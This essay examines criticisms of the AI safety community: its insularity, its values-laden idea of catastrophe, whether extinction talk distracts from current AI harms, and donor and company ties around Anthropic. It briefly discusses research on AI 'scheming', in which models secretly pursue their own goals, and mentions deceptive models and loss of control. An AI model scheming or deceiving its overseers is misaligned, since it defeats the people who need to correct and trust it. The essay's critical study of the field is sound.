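A new member of Congress who wants advice on extinction risk will probably talk to someone from a small community whose members know one another and often share a funder. Critics say that this community talks mainly to itself, that its concerns draw attention away from other harms, and that a few donors and companies have too much say in it. People often make these complaints together, but each needs its own evidence, because a group can be insular without drawing attention away from other harms, and one donor can fund people who disagree.

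### How insular is AI safety?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how members of the community come to share values and ways of judging evidence through four channels: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It gives the example of an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company, and then spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student's ideas about AI risk come from the same people at every stage.

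Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of the AI safety community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas will keep reaching governments. But the researchers chose to describe this community in depth rather than compare it with others, so their study can't show whether it is unusually closed. Doctors and economists also have their own conferences, career paths and prizes.

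In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller compare AI safety, which deals with problems such as deceptive models and loss of control, with AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 into the two fields. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom.

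They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. Their figures for each camp imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half of the links would have joined a safety researcher and an ethics researcher.

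That is a large gap, but the method probably exaggerates it. The method assigns researchers to camps by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write about bias together both move towards the ethics camp. The camps also overlap more than the 83.1% suggests, since about half of authors with two or more papers used keywords from both lists.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other. But when they assigned people to camps at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from how computer scientists collaborate in general. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five co-author links, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

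An MP can consult both camps even if the camps never write a paper together, so none of this measures what politicians hear. It may matter more to an MP whether anyone outside the circle has checked its claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The study was a small pilot that Navaie coded alone. It had no comparison group, so independent checks may be just as rare elsewhere in computer science.

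Some researchers worry that the community's shared expectations affect how it interprets its results. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. The paper compares this research with studies of ape language 50 years ago, when confirmation bias misled scientists. It points out that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers reporting rogue behaviour, and that they already thought very powerful AI might arrive soon. The critics still think scheming deserves serious study.

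This kind of insularity makes it hard for a minister to tell how many independent opinions they are hearing. For example, the three bodies that recommended a chief risk officer for Britain overlapped.

### A small group's idea of catastrophe

One of the most thorough criticisms of the field came from two of its own researchers, Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that a narrow group should not define humanity's risks. They think human extinction is well worth studying, but they object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they say has dominated the subject since Bostrom's early papers.

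This approach combines the hope that technology will let humans become something better with the view that we should create as much total wellbeing as possible. It also holds that effects on the distant future can matter more than effects on people alive today. These beliefs change what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's original definition, both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a world where people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would be existential catastrophes.

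Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions only by their results. Total utilitarianism, which the techno-utopian approach relies on, is only one of these theories. They acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

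Cremer and Kemp also think these values affect the advice that governments receive. Toby Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. *Future Proof*, the report for British policymakers that Ord helped write, gave similar advice. Someone less enthusiastic about advanced technology might have asked for a ban first. Cremer and Kemp also warn that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify mass surveillance or emergency powers.

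Some of this criticism is now out of date. By 2026 several of the field's best-known campaigners were asking for a ban on superintelligence. The philosophy has had little visible effect on legislation. Congress defined existential risk as extinction alone, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted, and the House of Lords inquiry on extreme risks discussed dams and solar storms. Politicians seem quite good at ignoring ideas their voters would find strange, but they can't easily correct for a danger that no adviser mentioned.

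### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has made this argument, as did *Nature* in a 2023 editorial. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved our full attention. Gebru is a critic of the industry that employed Clegg, so the argument can serve quite different interests.

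*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' argument that present harms get less attention because talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, gives technology executives control of the debate, and turns legislators towards future problems. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, that more money for AI could pay for work on both present and future harms, and that many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had no stake in an AI company. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't neutral.

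In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential threat headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than an existential disaster.

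One result suggested that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But in the third, which had 4,800 new participants, those who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't simply stop people worrying about another. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on biased welfare decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the effects on official agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

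The examples from governments are mixed. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit in favour of cyber attacks and weapons. The field's main worry is extinction, so it doesn't clearly explain the change. A House of Lords report called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. At least some British politicians had therefore heard the opposing argument and accepted it. The article also argues that wealthy people in richer countries decide which AI risks matter most, while countries such as Kenya have already suffered from online misinformation.

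Researchers could count the hearings, grants and official reports on AI bias before and after May 2023, when extinction became front-page news. But ChatGPT had increased interest in every kind of AI harm, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the extinction coverage. A more basic problem for the distraction argument is that some policies address both kinds of harm. An outside auditor, for instance, could test the same model for bias and for dangerous abilities. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of the Cambridge centre asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of harm and the connections between them.

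### The accusations about Anthropic's allies

In September 2026, complaints about the field's donors and companies became part of the Trump administration's case against AI regulation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". The attacks came just after several leaders of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

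Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. The adviser called his family's ties to the movement, through his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, "The Anthropic knot".

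Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Dario Amodei has said he isn't a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". But Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. Those ties could influence the company even if its leaders don't call themselves effective altruists.

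Other accusers focused on organisations that present themselves as independent. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry". In October, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleged "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown.

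Several of the ties are well documented, including Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Transformer reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and leading AI companies. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

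The conclusions that critics draw from the ties are weaker. In a post on X, Bass (2026) estimated that Moskovitz's foundation held more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares and concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if the estimate is right, the money would come from a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic, not from the company. That would still be a reason for caution, because a funder with such a large stake might prefer an evaluator that went easy on Anthropic's models.

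But Bass mainly accuses the network of causing too much alarm, on the theory that fear leads to regulation that benefits Anthropic. Bass could then read a mild report from METR as protecting the company and a frightening one as promoting its business, so METR's reports can't test the theory. A better test would be to compare METR's findings about Anthropic's models with those of an evaluator that had no shared donors.

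Some of the other evidence has little to do with independence. The Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on the accuracy of METR's tests. Wang's charge of coordination is also less damaging than it sounds, since people who want a law usually plan their campaign together, though it would be more serious if they had hidden who was paying.

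A milder dispute had arisen in May, when Lucas (2026) reported in *AI Claims Political Neutrality* that three groups advising Anthropic on elections had received money from left-leaning donors. A company spokesperson replied that its partners' "affiliations and funding span the political spectrum". The article partly supports this, since one of the three groups was a centre-right think tank.

People who want stricter limits on AI also complain about these ties. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too close to the companies and fears that this will lead to too little regulation, whereas Trump's allies fear too much. We can't tell who is right just from the fact that the connections exist.

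There is better evidence that funders influence research than that they control politicians. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. This is one critic's judgement, but it is plausible in a field with one dominant donor. Researchers who need grants have a reason to propose projects that donor already likes, and politicians won't hear about the projects that researchers didn't propose.

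### The case for a close network

Every technical area of government depends on networks of experts. Specialists in vaccines or nuclear weapons, like those in existential risk, study together, review each other's work and recommend each other for jobs. Critics of the Horizon fellowships rarely object to the much older schemes that send scientists to Congress. If closeness alone disqualified advisers, ministers would have few experts to consult on most difficult subjects.

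The AI industry also has far better access to ministers than the field does, at least in Britain. Weakening the field's network would probably mean that ministers hear more from companies, not that they get a more balanced set of advisers.

A new risk also lacks a natural constituency. Farmers can see that they share an interest and form a lobby, but nobody knows whether they will die in an engineered pandemic in 2045, and people who haven't been born can't lobby at all. Most governments and universities had shown little interest in funding the early work, so without a few wealthy donors there would have been almost no research, at least for the first decade.

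Finally, trust saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He compared three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. People who already know each other can share an alarming result the afternoon they find it. If a dangerous model is about to be released, a slow, impartial process could reach the right answer too late to help.

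These are strong arguments for having a network, but they don't justify keeping it small. Speed helps only if the network is right, and a close group can act quickly on a shared mistake. The lack of a constituency was also a better excuse for a small network in 2010 than it is now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. AI safety and populist groups together outspent the tech right in the 2026 elections.

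The field has found allies far outside its original circle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that labour unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had signed a declaration of AI priorities. These allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, and they have their own reasons for supporting or opposing a rule, so they are useful to a politician who wants a second opinion.

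### What might widen the circle

The easiest remedy is to disclose these ties. Published grants, tax filings and election records have already revealed many of them, and a minister who knows that two advisers share a donor can treat their agreement with more caution. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more clearly. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. Politicians may be more suspicious than the volunteers were, but naming a donor is probably not enough by itself.

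Open calls for evidence help people who have no introduction. The Cambridge centre submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on AI this way. Organisations with paid staff still have an advantage, since they can spare someone to write a submission. The committee also chooses whom to hear in person. It could reserve some places at its hearings for people none of its members or advisers had met, then check whether the final report used their evidence as often as everyone else's.

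Wider recruitment might also reduce shared mistakes. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which about 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group of better ones. Variety in that model means different ways of looking for an answer, so hiring people from different backgrounds who have all read the same forums might achieve little. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, which would at least put people with different methods on the same project.

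Cremer and Kemp's most ambitious proposal is to send the field's policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. The members, usually chosen by lot, hear from experts, discuss the question over several weekends and vote. Cremer and Kemp expect citizens to be more cautious than their governments about dangerous technology, and point to climate assemblies that recommended sweeping changes.

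Governments have treated such recommendations very differently. In Ireland, an assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020, and the following year they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Assemblies can evidently deal with difficult subjects, but they can't make a reluctant government act.

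An assembly on AI would also depend on experts to explain the subject, so whoever chose the experts would have considerable influence. One solution would be to let supporters and critics of the field each choose half of them. A parliament would be a better host than a foundation or an AI company, because people who distrust the network would probably distrust an assembly that its donors had paid for. In 2023, for example, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in involving the public in setting rules for AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online criticises the programme because one of the programme's advisers had earlier suggested restrictions on Trump's Facebook account.
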